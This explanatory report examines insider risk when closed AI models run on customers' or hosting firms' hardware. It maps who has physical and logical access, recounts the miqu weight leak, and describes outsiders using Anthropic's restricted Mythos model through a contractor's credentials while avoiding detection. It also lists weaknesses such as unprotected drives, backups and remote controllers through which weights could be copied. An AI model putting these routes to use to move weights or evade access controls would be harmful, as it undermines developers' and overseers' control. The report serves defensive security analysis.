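# Insider risk when companies host closed AI models on their own premises without security-cleared staff

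## What does it mean to run a closed model on a customer's own premises?

A closed AI model is one whose developer does not publish its weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Most users reach a closed model over the internet, and it runs on machines operated by the developer or a partner cloud company. In an on-premises deployment, the model instead runs on hardware in a facility that the customer controls, or that a hosting firm controls for the customer. Google, the Canadian developer Cohere and the French developer Mistral all sell some version of this.

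The host is the organisation whose facility the model runs in. A host administrator is any employee or contractor with privileged or physical access to the hosting hardware. In an ordinary company, that means the IT department and any outside firms it hires. Insider risk is the danger that people in such positions of trust do harm, on purpose or by accident. Every organisation has this risk, but with a hosted closed model, the loss falls on the model's owner rather than the insider's employer.

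### Weights, and why nobody can recall a copy

Training a model consists largely of adjusting an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model gives useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, and puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored in a set of files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable hardware can run the model without the developer. A 2024 report on securing model weights by the research institute RAND called them the "crown jewels" of a developer's work.

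Copying a file leaves the original in place, so someone can steal weights without anything appearing to be missing. The developer also cannot recall the copy. Bengio and colleagues note that when a developer deliberately publishes a model, a website can later take the files down, but people who have already downloaded them keep them. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) extends the point to private transfers, counting weights among the releases that a developer cannot withdraw, whether it publishes them openly or shares them with a known partner. An on-premises customer is a known partner. A contract may require that customer to delete the files when the licence ends, but the developer then relies on the customer to do so.

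*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do when it hosts a model itself: monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, revoke a customer's access, or discontinue the model. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. The safeguards inside the model offer little protection either. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. The paper's argument concerns published weights, which differ from a licensed copy in a locked server room, but it applies in full once someone takes that copy out of the room.

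The usual classifications do not fit this case well. Bengio and colleagues' illustrative scale of access runs from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chatbots and APIs (interfaces through which a customer's software sends requests to the model), to weights that anyone may download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws its critical line at public availability, with developers on the closed side still able to update filters, revoke access or shut the system down. A closed model on a customer's hardware belongs on the closed side because the public cannot download it. Yet a complete copy is in a building the developer does not control, and the developer may be unable to do any of those things.

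### Four arrangements

Vendors use "private", "sovereign" and "on-premises" loosely, and the differences matter for who can reach the machine.

In a private cloud account, the customer rents an isolated part of a cloud company's data centre and runs the model there. Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* describes this option on the Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle clouds, where the customer manages the deployment with Cohere's guidance. This is not strictly on-premises deployment, because the building and hardware belong to the cloud company, but the customer's administrators do run the software that contains the model. Cohere rates the protection for the customer's data as "somewhat less rigorous" than on the customer's own hardware.

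A connected server stands in the customer's building and keeps a network link to the developer. Google Distributed Cloud, which Google uses to offer its Gemini models outside its own data centres, has a connected version. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes this version as software that Google manages on the customer's own hardware, while Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud* describes it as Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre. Either way, the developer can at least update the software over the link, but how much else it can see or stop depends on the product.

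An air-gapped system has no network connection to the internet or to the developer. To install software, staff download the files on a machine with internet access, carry them across on an external hard drive or thumb drive, and compare a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to detect any changes, according to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*. Google Cloud's *Sovereign Cloud* advertises that Google can neither reach the system remotely nor shut it down. Google Cloud's *Delivering a secure, open, and sovereign digital world* says the customer may also appoint a third party to operate the system instead of Google. Some of the administrators then work for neither the developer nor the customer.

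The last arrangement puts the machine in a hosting firm's data centre. According to TechIntelPro's *Cirrascale Brings Gemini On-Premises via Google Distributed Cloud* (2026), Cirrascale Cloud Services announced in April 2026 that it would run Gemini this way for public bodies and companies, on connected or air-gapped systems. "On-premises" is a loose description, since the premises are Cirrascale's. The arrangement also adds the hosting firm's technicians, who are near the hardware. The developer employs neither them nor the customer's administrators, who may hold privileges on the system.

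### Why customers want the model in the building

The features of these arrangements that worry the developer are largely the ones the customer is paying for. A bank or a ministry, for example, is attracted to a system because Google cannot reach it or switch it off.

The first reason companies run closed models on their own premises is to control where their data is kept. Some laws and contracts require data to stay in a particular country, and companies also worry about foreign authorities demanding it. Google Cloud's *State of infrastructure in the agentic AI era* (2026) surveyed 1,402 senior IT decision makers in 12 countries and found that 48% were giving priority to infrastructure with controls on where data resides. Google sells such infrastructure, and the survey covered only people at larger companies who already thought AI important to their future, so the figure doesn't represent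 businesses in general. But in TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support*, Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate also said that many enterprises were finding they could not move some of their data to the cloud even if they wanted to.

Companies also host models locally to keep their documents secret. A company that sends documents to a developer's API has to trust the developer with them. *Position* (Huang, Li et al., 2024), a paper arguing for local hosting of closed models, says that banks, hospitals and governments often require everything to stay on their own infrastructure. Another reason is speed, which matters most in factories. Samsung SDS, the South Korean IT company, runs Gemini locally to analyse sensor data and predict when machines will need maintenance. In a testimonial that Sambi quotes, its chief executive mentions both avoiding the delay of the cloud and keeping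 control of the company's intellectual property.

Companies with these needs could run an openly published model instead, and many do. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) cites an estimate from the market research firm IDC that on-premises systems accounted for 15.9% of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025. That figure covers all on-premises AI, and closed models are presumably a small part of it. When Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini on customers' premises, TechTarget described it as the first proprietary frontier model available that way. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones, so hosting a closed model gives the customer a worthwhile but limited advantage.

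Hosting a closed model on a customer's premises moves risk to the vendor, so it would be inaccurate to say that it simply ends the trade-off between giving up control of one's data and settling for a weaker model, as StorageNewsletter's *Cirrascale Expands Model Offerings to Include Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud* declares. According to Huang and colleagues, when the data stays with the user, the vendor loses control over how people use the model and faces a greater danger of theft. The developer has to trust the customer's staff with the model's weights, whereas a customer using an API has to trust the developer's staff with its data.

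### Insiders and administrators

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts as an insider anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. Most of these people never harm anyone. For the security of weights, it is more useful to define an insider as a person who misuses, or is careless with, access they were legitimately given. Neither this definition nor the one in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) requires intent. The paper's definition requires only authorised access and an action that can do damage, specifically to national security in the cases it considers.

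Malicious insiders act on their own behalf. CISA mentions people who want revenge for a missed promotion or a dismissal, and others who take proprietary data hoping to advance their careers.

Careless insiders mean no harm, but they might let a stranger follow them through a secure door, put off installing a security update, or misplace a portable drive. Misplacing a drive is plausible around an air-gapped system, where staff carry drives in and out as part of their job.

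A recruited or coerced insider acts for someone outside the organisation. CISA calls such cases collusive and notes that the outsiders are often cybercriminals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists financial pressure, foreign recruitment and ideology as causes, and The Cipher Brief, a security news outlet, adds the need to protect oneself from harm, which covers blackmail and threats. *AI Security Priorities* also describes impostors who, instead of recruiting an employee, get IT jobs themselves using stolen identities and AI-generated images. A check at hiring may expose an impostor, but it can't protect against an outsider approaching an honest administrator three years later.

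CISA lists contractors and vendors as a separate "third-party" type of insider threat, but this category is based on who pays them, not on their motives. A contractor can be malicious, careless or recruited like anyone else. CISA revised its guide to insider threats on September 9, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the additions include material on access control, visitor screening and employees who leave on bad terms, all of which are relevant to securing a server room.

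A host administrator installs, updates and repairs the system that holds the model's weights. The company may also have thousands of users, but they send prompts and receive answers without direct access to the weights. A determined user can train an imitation on those answers, but this is slower than copying the weights and produces a different model. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists rogue administrators with root privileges (unrestricted control of the operating system) among those who can inspect a machine's memory and extract prompts or weights from it. Hardware that keeps memory encrypted can narrow this access, but it still requires trust in other parties.

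Administrators also skip most of the work that an outside thief has to do. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) points out that insiders at organisations deploying AI already have legitimate credentials and know the systems, so they need no elaborate intrusion. They can also get the weights out more easily. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) studies a remote intruder who has broken into the server and must still move a very large quantity of data out over the network. The paper expressly excludes the physical insider, who does not face that obstacle. Monitoring outgoing traffic, a sensible defence against hackers, is therefore much less effective against people who work beside the machine.

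An administrator can also abuse access without stealing anything. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of Terry Childs, San Francisco's principal network engineer, who legitimately controlled the city's fibre-optic network and denied others administrative control over parts of it.

### People without clearances

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person may handle classified material. The government investigates the person first and continues to review them for as long as they keep the access. It grants a clearance because a post requires one, and a private company cannot order one for its database team as it might order a criminal-record check. Most companies do no classified work, so their IT staff have no clearances and no way to get them. Even AI developers have too little of this kind of vetting, and *AI Security Priorities* argues for extending clearances, or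 something like them, to AI companies.

Whether administrators with access to model weights are vetted depends, rather arbitrarily, on the customer's data. Google Cloud states that Google Distributed Cloud is authorised to host Secret and Top Secret work for the US government. The administrators of such a system need clearances because of the government's data, and their vetting incidentally helps protect any model weights on the same machines. A hospital or car factory running the same model would not need to clear its administrators.

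The developer has a contract with the customer, but the people with physical access to the machine may not have signed it. They are the customer's employees, the hosting firm's technicians and perhaps a subcontractor's engineer. The developer neither employs nor vets them, so it is unclear what it can ask of them.

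## Who runs the machines in the Google, Cohere and Mistral offerings?

Who runs the machines depends on what the customer buys. Staff from Google, a local partner or the customer may run Google's air-gapped system. With Google's connected version, the customer buys and maintains the server, and Google manages the software on it. Cohere and Mistral deliver a model as software and leave nearly everything else to the customer. Amazon Web Services (AWS) began offering closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI in customers' buildings in December 2026, on the condition that only AWS staff operate the machines.

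People can have physical or logical access to a machine. Someone with physical access can stand beside the hardware, open it, and plug things in or remove them. Someone with logical access can log in and give the machine commands, often from another room or country. An electrician usually has only physical access, and a remote database administrator only logical access. In a small IT department, one person may well have both. Encryption may stop some of these people from reading the weights, even though they all have some access to the system.

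### Google's air-gapped system

According to Google Cloud, Google surveys the customer's site for space, power, cooling and connectivity, then sends a plan to a hardware provider, which ships the equipment already fitted into racks. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* says that the hardware and software come together, so customers can't install the software on servers they already own, and that a production system needs at least four racks. The equipment follows industry standards rather than Google's custom designs, which makes it easier to buy and repair but also means that many technicians outside Google are familiar with it.

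Staff bring the software in on a portable drive, separately from the racks. If the model travels the same way, the person carrying the drive is better placed to copy it than the people delivering the racks, so the delivery crew is probably not the main worry.

Google Cloud's *Documentation audiences for Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* divides the people who work with the installed system into three groups.

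The infrastructure operator group runs the whole installation. Its teams test and set up the hardware, configure the network and storage, respond to incidents, and install updates and patches. This work requires both physical and logical access, so if anyone is in a position to copy the weights, it is somebody in this group.

The platform administrator group takes over managing the environment after deployment. It typically includes the customer's IT, network and database administrators, security engineers, compliance auditors and billing staff. They decide who may use the system, allocate computing and storage, and run backups. An administrator who controls storage and backups may be able to reach the model's files without entering the server room, depending on where the system keeps them and how it protects them.

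The application operator group builds and runs the software that employees use. Its members are developers, data scientists and machine-learning engineers, some of whom deploy their own models. They can send Gemini as many prompts as they like, but prompting it doesn't give them access to its weights.

These groups describe jobs and do not in themselves restrict access. Google notes that every organisation defines its roles differently and that several roles may share a task, so a company with a small team could give one engineer work from two of the groups. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks* lists role-based access control as a way to keep the groups apart, by giving each person only the permissions their role requires. An administrator still has to decide who gets which role. Google's list of infrastructure tasks also includes passing problems on to "data center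 operating teams". These teams run the building and are near the racks every day, but they belong to none of the three groups.

The customer chooses who employs the infrastructure operators. As of June 2025, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* offered operation by Google, a trusted partner, or a combination of the two. Google supports the partner, and the partner supports the customer. Google's first such partner was Proximus, a Belgian telecoms company, which covered Belgium and Luxembourg. In its own *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Telindus, a Luxembourg IT company, promotes the partner-run version as a way for customers to control who has access to their data. Google also says the air-gapped product lets customers host, control and manage the infrastructure themselves, so a customer's own employees may be able to do the operators' work.

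Google says on the same 2025 page that customers can choose the operators' citizenship and clearances. This is the closest any of Google's descriptions comes to clearance vetting, but the customer has to ask for it, and a customer without secret data of its own probably won't. The platform administrators are usually the customer's own staff, so choosing cleared operators doesn't ensure that the administrators are cleared.

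Ordinary companies buy this system. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) lists the Japanese telecoms provider KDDI and the technology company Liquid C2 among the early adopters, along with three public agencies in Singapore. Google Cloud acknowledges in general terms that insider threats and physical compromise are among the risks to air-gapped clouds, and it recommends strict access controls and continuous monitoring.

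### Gemini on a server the customer owns

The connected version of Gemini needs far less equipment. As Google Cloud described it in June 2026, the customer orders a specific server, the Dell XE9680 with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs (the specialised chips that do most of an AI model's calculations), and installs it on its own premises. The customer can order the Gemini software only after installing the server, and gives Google the server's identification numbers when it does. A Google technician visits to install and configure the software. After that, Google works mostly over the internet, using a constant connection to manage the software and check that the server is still running the approved version.

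Google's pages differ on who is responsible for the hardware. Shirodkar (2025), announcing Gemini's arrival on the platform, called Google Distributed Cloud "fully managed" and told customers they could buy the machines through Google or their preferred channels. Another Google page refers to Google-managed hardware in the customer's data centre. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*, last updated on July 29, 2026, is the clearest and most recent source. It says that Google supplies, deploys and manages the software, while the customer is responsible for "procuring, deploying, and maintaining" the hardware. The older descriptions may not be wrong, since they cover products ranging from a single server to hundreds of racks, but the July 2026 overview is the better source for Gemini on a connected server.

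Maintenance is the important part for insider risk, because somebody has to replace the server's drives, fans and power supplies when they fail. In most companies that person will be an in-house technician, an employee of an outsourced IT firm, or an engineer sent by Dell. The Google technician who installed the software will have left by then. Six of the server's drives store data for the protected virtual machines that run Gemini. A technician who replaces one of them leaves with some of that data, so the protection on those drives matters a great deal.

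The Dell server also contains a remote access controller, a small built-in computer that lets administrators manage the machine over a network, even when its main operating system is off. This is convenient for a company whose IT staff work in another city. But it also gives some people low-level control of the hardware without entering the building, so a list of server room keyholders will not include them.

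Many more companies can afford a single server than four racks. Dell's *A Partnership Made for Data Control* advertised Gemini on a related Dell server with one predictable licence fee per machine, which would suit a company that wanted just one. Smaller customers tend to have smaller IT teams, and a team of two has difficulty dividing duties.

### Cirrascale's machines

Cirrascale, the American hosting firm, offers Gemini on a similar machine. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes the machine as an appliance with eight Nvidia GPUs, made by Dell and certified by Google. Network World (2026) reported that organisations could run Gemini on their own premises or in Cirrascale's data centres.

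The appliance's location changes who has physical access to it. In Cirrascale's own data centre, Cirrascale's technicians have that access, and the customer's staff may never see the machine. Cirrascale blurs this in its April 2026 press release by describing customers as running Gemini "within their own infrastructure in Cirrascale data centers". If the appliance goes to the customer's site instead, the customer's staff are beside it every day, and Cirrascale's people presumably visit or help remotely.

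Cirrascale promises a "hands-on team" that sets customers up, keeps their systems running, and handles performance tuning and scaling. In *Private AI Just Got a Lot More Powerful*, LaPan (2026) presents this as the selling point, since customers don't have to manage the operational complexity themselves. Tuning and scaling normally require logical access to at least part of the system, so Cirrascale's engineers are likely to have both physical and logical access. An air-gapped machine adds to their work, because Google can't update it remotely and someone on site must do it.

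Using a hosting firm could be better or worse for Google than putting a server in the customer's building. It puts another employer between Google and the people near the hardware. But one professional host with fifty customers probably needs fewer technicians than the fifty customers would, and Google has to ask only one firm about its hiring practices. I expect these advantages to outweigh the drawback of the extra employer, provided Google does ask.

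### Software that the customer installs itself

Cohere does not need to send a technician to the customer's site. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, the customer receives a licence key and a list of containers, which are packages that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. The customer's engineers use the key to download the containers and then run them. Cohere tells the customer which GPUs, drivers and software versions each model requires.

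The customer does everything else. Cohere expects it to buy the GPUs and servers, check that the drivers are compatible and install the supporting software, with guidance from Cohere. The finished system can be cut off from outside networks. Most such deployments use Kubernetes, a program for running containers across many machines, so the customer's Kubernetes administrators may be able to access the model.

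The licence key controls who can download a container from Cohere, but it does not obviously control what happens to the container afterwards. Companies commonly keep containers in an internal store, back up that store, and try new versions on a test server before putting them into regular use. A single licensed model could then exist in four places, looked after by different people: the store, its backup, the test server, and the server that people think of as "the AI system".

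Mistral arranges private installation of its closed models with each customer. NVIDIA's *Mistral Medium 3 Overview* directs anyone who wants to run Medium 3, a model from May 2025, in their own environment to contact Mistral. NVIDIA also describes a private licence for the model and packages it in ready-to-deploy containers, so the customer's engineers probably install it much as they would a Cohere model. Mistral's staff sometimes help. On Mistral's home page, an Airbus executive praises the "made-to-measure support of Mistral experts", which could mean anything from giving advice to operating the system.

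Customers can download the weights of models that Mistral publishes. In a tutorial by the cloud company Hyperstack for Mistral Medium 3.5, the user accepts a licence on Hugging Face, a website that distributes AI models, and downloads the files to the server's disk. The user also gives every account on the machine permission to read and change the folder that holds them. This hardly matters for published weights, but an engineer who did the same with a closed model would let anyone with a login copy it.

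### Machines that only the vendor may operate

AWS does nearly all of this work for the customer. In what it calls an AI Factory, AWS installs and runs its own computing equipment in the customer's data centre, and the customer provides the space, power and cooling. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announced on December 2 that Anthropic's Claude models would be available this way, the first time customers could have them on their own premises. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models were becoming available too.

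AWS says only its own personnel may operate the equipment. At a customer's request, it can also require the local staff to have a particular nationality or security clearance. As with Google's air-gapped system, this is an option for customers with secrets of their own. The difference is that an AWS customer who doesn't ask for it still has AWS employees running the equipment, rather than its own IT staff.

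Amazon states that AWS meets security requirements that Anthropic set, but it does not list them. So at least one developer has made its host's security a condition of putting a closed model in another company's building.

AWS installs AI Factories in data centres that customers own or in space they lease from another company, so the guards, electricians and cooling engineers don't work for AWS. These people still have some physical access but no legitimate logical access, which leaves them in a much weaker position than a Cohere customer's administrator.

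The customer gives up independence in this arrangement. *Claude on-premises* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that neither AWS nor Anthropic describes a way to run the system without a network connection, and that the two companies decide which models the customer can have. Cornelißen compares this to a customer bringing a cage into its own house while AWS and Anthropic keep the key. This will not satisfy a ministry that wants a system nobody abroad can switch off. Amazon lists the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian energy company Petrobras and the legal technology firm Forlex among the interested organisations.

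Google is moving in the other direction with Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners run. *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年* (葉, 2026) reports that Google announced in November 2026 that it planned to bring Gemini to this service, but gave no launch date. The local operator could run the system for up to 12 months without any connection to Google, and could block Google's updates. If Gemini arrives, a partner's employees will be able to run a closed model for up to a year without Google being able to see or patch the system.

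### Which of these models are closed

A leak harms the developer much less if anyone can already download the model. Gemini is closed on both versions of Google's platform, the connected server and the air-gapped system. In June 2026 the connected server listed only Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was already available on the air-gapped system in August 2025. Lagonsin (2026) reported in October, in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, that the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the air-gapped system. That system also runs open models from Google's Gemma family and from Mistral.

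Claude is also a closed model, and AWS offers more than the small versions. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) lists Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, with Fable available in a limited number of regions. The OpenAI models in the AWS offering are also proprietary, according to Business Quarter.

Mistral has mostly removed the problem by publishing its weights. Medium 3 was an exception. Willison (2025), in *Medium is the new large*, noted that it was proprietary, although customers could host it themselves on as few as four GPUs. Its successor, Medium 3.5, can be downloaded under what FoxxeLabs' *Mistral AI's Medium 3.5* describes as a modified version of MIT, a permissive software licence. MintMCP lists Mistral Large 3 as the company's open flagship but warns that deployment rights vary by model. A leak of Medium 3 today would embarrass Mistral,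 but the stolen weights would probably be less useful to a thief than Medium 3.5.

Companies can train Mistral's models further for their own needs, according to The Decoder's *EU's leading AI startup Mistral unveils Medium 3 and Le Chat Enterprise*. The resulting weights are not public, even when the original model is, and they may reflect confidential documents. If an administrator copies them, the customer bears most of the loss.

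Cohere's deployment guide covers the Command models, which generate text, and the Embed and Rerank models, which help with search. It describes the same delivery process for all of them, whether or not their weights are public, so the stakes depend on the model.

Corporate IT staff therefore don't run all of the most valuable models in this group, because AWS operates the machines that hold Claude and OpenAI's models. Uncleared employees of a customer, partner or hosting firm are most likely to look after closed weights when the product is Gemini, a closed Cohere model or an older Mistral model.

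### Repairs, outsourcing and old drives

Several people who handle these machines are not on any vendor's list of roles. Many companies hire an outside firm to run their servers, and its employees may log in from abroad with the same privileges as an in-house administrator. Manufacturers also send engineers to make repairs, sometimes through subcontractors. These engineers come for an afternoon, and the customer may know little more than their names.

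Someone also has to dispose of the hardware. Where the customer owns the server, as with connected Gemini or Cohere on the customer's premises, the customer presumably has to wipe the drives, destroy them or hand them to a disposal company. A drive that is too broken to wipe may still contain readable data, and the manufacturer may want it back under warranty. Google's account of its air-gapped system explains how the racks arrive but not who disposes of them. For AWS and Cirrascale, the company that runs the equipment would be the obvious one to dispose of it.

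The table shows the typical position for each role. The entries for repair, building and disposal staff follow from the nature of their work, and a particular customer may arrange things differently.

| Role | Usual employer | Physical access | Logical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, Google air-gapped | Google, a partner or the customer | Full | Full, across the whole system |
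| Platform administrator, Google air-gapped | Customer or outsourced IT firm | Often none | Users, storage, networks and backups |
| Application operator, Google air-gapped | Customer | None | Applications and prompts |
| Server administrator, connected Gemini | Customer or outsourced IT firm | Full | Hardware controls; Google manages the software |
| Server administrator, Cohere or Mistral | Customer or outsourced IT firm | Full, unless working remotely | Full, including the downloaded containers or files |
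| Google installation technician, connected Gemini | Google | During the visit | During installation |
| Hosting-firm engineer | Cirrascale | Full in its own data centres | Probably enough to tune and update the system |
| AI Factory operator | AWS | Full | Manages the infrastructure; AWS's design aims to keep operators out of memory |
| Repair engineer | Dell or a subcontractor | During repairs | Usually diagnostic tools only |
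| Guards, electricians and cooling engineers | Customer or data-centre landlord | Near the racks | None |
| Disposal worker | Contractor hired by the hardware's owner | Takes the drives away | None, but could read an unprotected drive elsewhere |

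## Have customers' staff and contractors leaked models, and how likely is it?

A customer's employee has leaked a closed model at least once. In the clearest public case, an employee of a company trying out a Mistral model posted a copy of the model's weights online in January 2024. Contractors in other industries have misused their access much more often, and those cases better show why people do it and what might have stopped them.

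### The miqu leak

An account called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. VentureBeat dated the upload to about January 28, 2024, but the commit history of miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* begins on January 26. An anonymous user soon linked to the files on 4chan, a message board. People noticed that the model used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and some guessed that "miqu" was short for "Mistral quantised".

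Quantising a model means storing each weight less precisely, which makes the files smaller and lets the model run on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. The file list miqudev published has three versions, of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, so the largest leaked version was around a third of the full size and would fit on an ordinary thumb drive.

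Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, ended the speculation within days by writing on X that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with "a few selected customers". Mistral finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the leak came about four months after customers could first have used the leaked model.

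The loss was bigger than "old" suggests. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* describes users' first tests, in which miqu matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most comparisons and beat Mistral Medium, a closed model Mistral was selling at the time, in some. Customers could now get something close to a paid product for free. However, nobody has reported any serious misuse of the leaked model, and Mistral was already working on better ones. A leak of a company's best current model would cost it far more.

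Mistral did very little about the leak in public. Mensch proposed a change, titled *Might consider attribution*, to the leaker's Hugging Face page, and the page's history shows that the change was made. He did not ask Hugging Face to remove the three files, which were still there a year later.

Removing the files would probably have achieved little by then. When one user asked for this in the Hugging Face discussion *Ethical issue(s)*, others replied that they had already downloaded the model or would upload it again themselves. Other people converted the files back into a trainable format and built new models from them. One of these, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which a user called wolfram made by repeating layers of the leaked model, was still available in August 2026. On its page, wolfram discloses that it contains leaked weights and argues that nobody owns the copyright in weights that a machine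 produced. Whether or not that is right, neither wolfram nor anyone else who downloaded the files had signed a contract with Mistral.

Mistral has not publicly named the customer or the employee, or said whether either faced consequences. The employee may have been an administrator, or equally a developer who had a copy for testing. "Over-enthusiastic" suggests someone who wanted to share an impressive model rather than sell it, but this is Mensch's description, not the employee's. It is unclear whether the watermark led Mistral to the customer or Mistral found out another way.

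The weights had no safeguard to stop them from working outside the customer's systems, and at least one employee could access them. Mensch said that Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the company may have decided that guarding it closely was not worth the effort, which would be reasonable for a model it expected to replace within months. The miqu leak is therefore weak evidence of how often people leak weights when a developer has tried hard to protect them.

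Miqu had a precedent. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and a copy was circulating publicly about a week later. The researchers were not paying customers and the model was not a commercial product, but the arrangement was similar in that Meta chose who could have the files and then had to rely on those people not to share them.

Both leaks are publicly known because somebody wanted the public to have the model. A person who sold the weights to a competitor or a foreign government would have good reason to keep the sale secret, as would the buyer, and copying the weights would leave the original files in place. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent enthusiasts, who are much easier to notice than spies but do less damage to national security.

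### Outsiders using Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, outsiders used Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, through a contractor's access. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced it on April 7 and limited it to organisations that would use it to improve their own security. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) counts 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations.

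A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which first reported the access two weeks later. One member worked for an outside contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that the group combined this person's credentials with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, an AI training company, to find the model. The group showed Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

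The outsiders sent the model prompts and received answers, as an ordinary user would. None of these reports describes anyone copying the weights, so the headlines that said the model had been "leaked" were misleading. Because the weights stayed where they were, Anthropic kept the control over its model that Mistral had lost over miqu.

The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its report, so evidently neither Anthropic nor the vendor had stopped it in two weeks. SiliconANGLE reported that the group had avoided offensive tasks to escape detection. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* mentions harmless uses such as building simple websites. Anthropic said it was investigating and had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment. Bloomberg's source claimed the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic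 models.

The missing safeguard seems to have been a way to limit the contractor's access to that person and their assigned work. Checking that the right employee is using an account, or restricting the account to the models its owner has been asked to evaluate, might have kept the others out. The Next Web describes the incident as a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls. The same gap exists between a developer and an on-premises customer, but the customer also holds the model's weights.

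David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that such an incident was "bound to happen". He said that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that every addition made a leak more likely. His point about numbers is sound, and by June Anthropic had extended access to about 200 organisations, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model if a random forum could, but the reporting contains no evidence for that, and a group with a contractor among its members is hardly random.

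### Contractors in other industries

Two leaks and a case of unauthorised use are too few to show much about motives. Contractors outside AI have been bribed, dismissed and impersonated, and the same could happen to people who look after a model.

One of the best-documented insider leaks happened at Coinbase, the largest American cryptocurrency exchange. Insurance Journal's *Coinbase Says Bribed Workers Leaked Data to Hacker Seeking $20 Million* (2025) reported that criminals bribed overseas support agents to copy customers' names, addresses, account data and images of identity documents. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and persuade the customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. In May 2025 they also demanded $20 million from Coinbase. The company refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, according to Infosecurity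 Magazine's *TaskUs Employees Behind Coinbase Breach, US Court Filing Alleges*.

Some of these agents worked for TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, according to a class action lawsuit that customers brought against it. The lawsuit alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of a customer's account (Fortune, 2025). One employee took as many as 200 photographs in a day, and had data on more than 10,000 customers on a phone when TaskUs discovered the scheme. The lawsuit also alleges that team leaders and operations managers took part.

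Coinbase's overseas support agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, as the newsletter writer Molly White noted, so at $200 each, 25 photographs would bring in a year's pay. Coinbase expected the breach to cost between $180 million and $400 million, according to Fortune. Someone who wants a closed model could offer an administrator many times their salary and still pay a tiny fraction of what the model cost to develop. Host administrators generally earn much more than these agents did, so a bribe would have to be larger, but the buyer would need to bribe only one of them.

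*Coinbase disclosed a data breach after an extortion attempt* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Coinbase had detected support staff looking at data without authorisation in earlier months and had promptly dismissed them. The dismissals ended their access but did nothing about the data they had already copied. The breach affected more than 69,000 customers. In December 2025, Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025) reported the arrest of a former agent, a year after the incident.

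Coinbase and its contractor had no effective limit on how many accounts one agent could view. A support agent needs to open the accounts of customers who ask for help, but has no obvious reason to photograph 200 accounts a day. A lower limit or a faster alert would have reduced the loss considerably, and a ban on phones at the desk would have made the photographs harder to take. Supervisors would ordinarily enforce such rules, but if the allegation about team leaders is true, they were working with the thieves.

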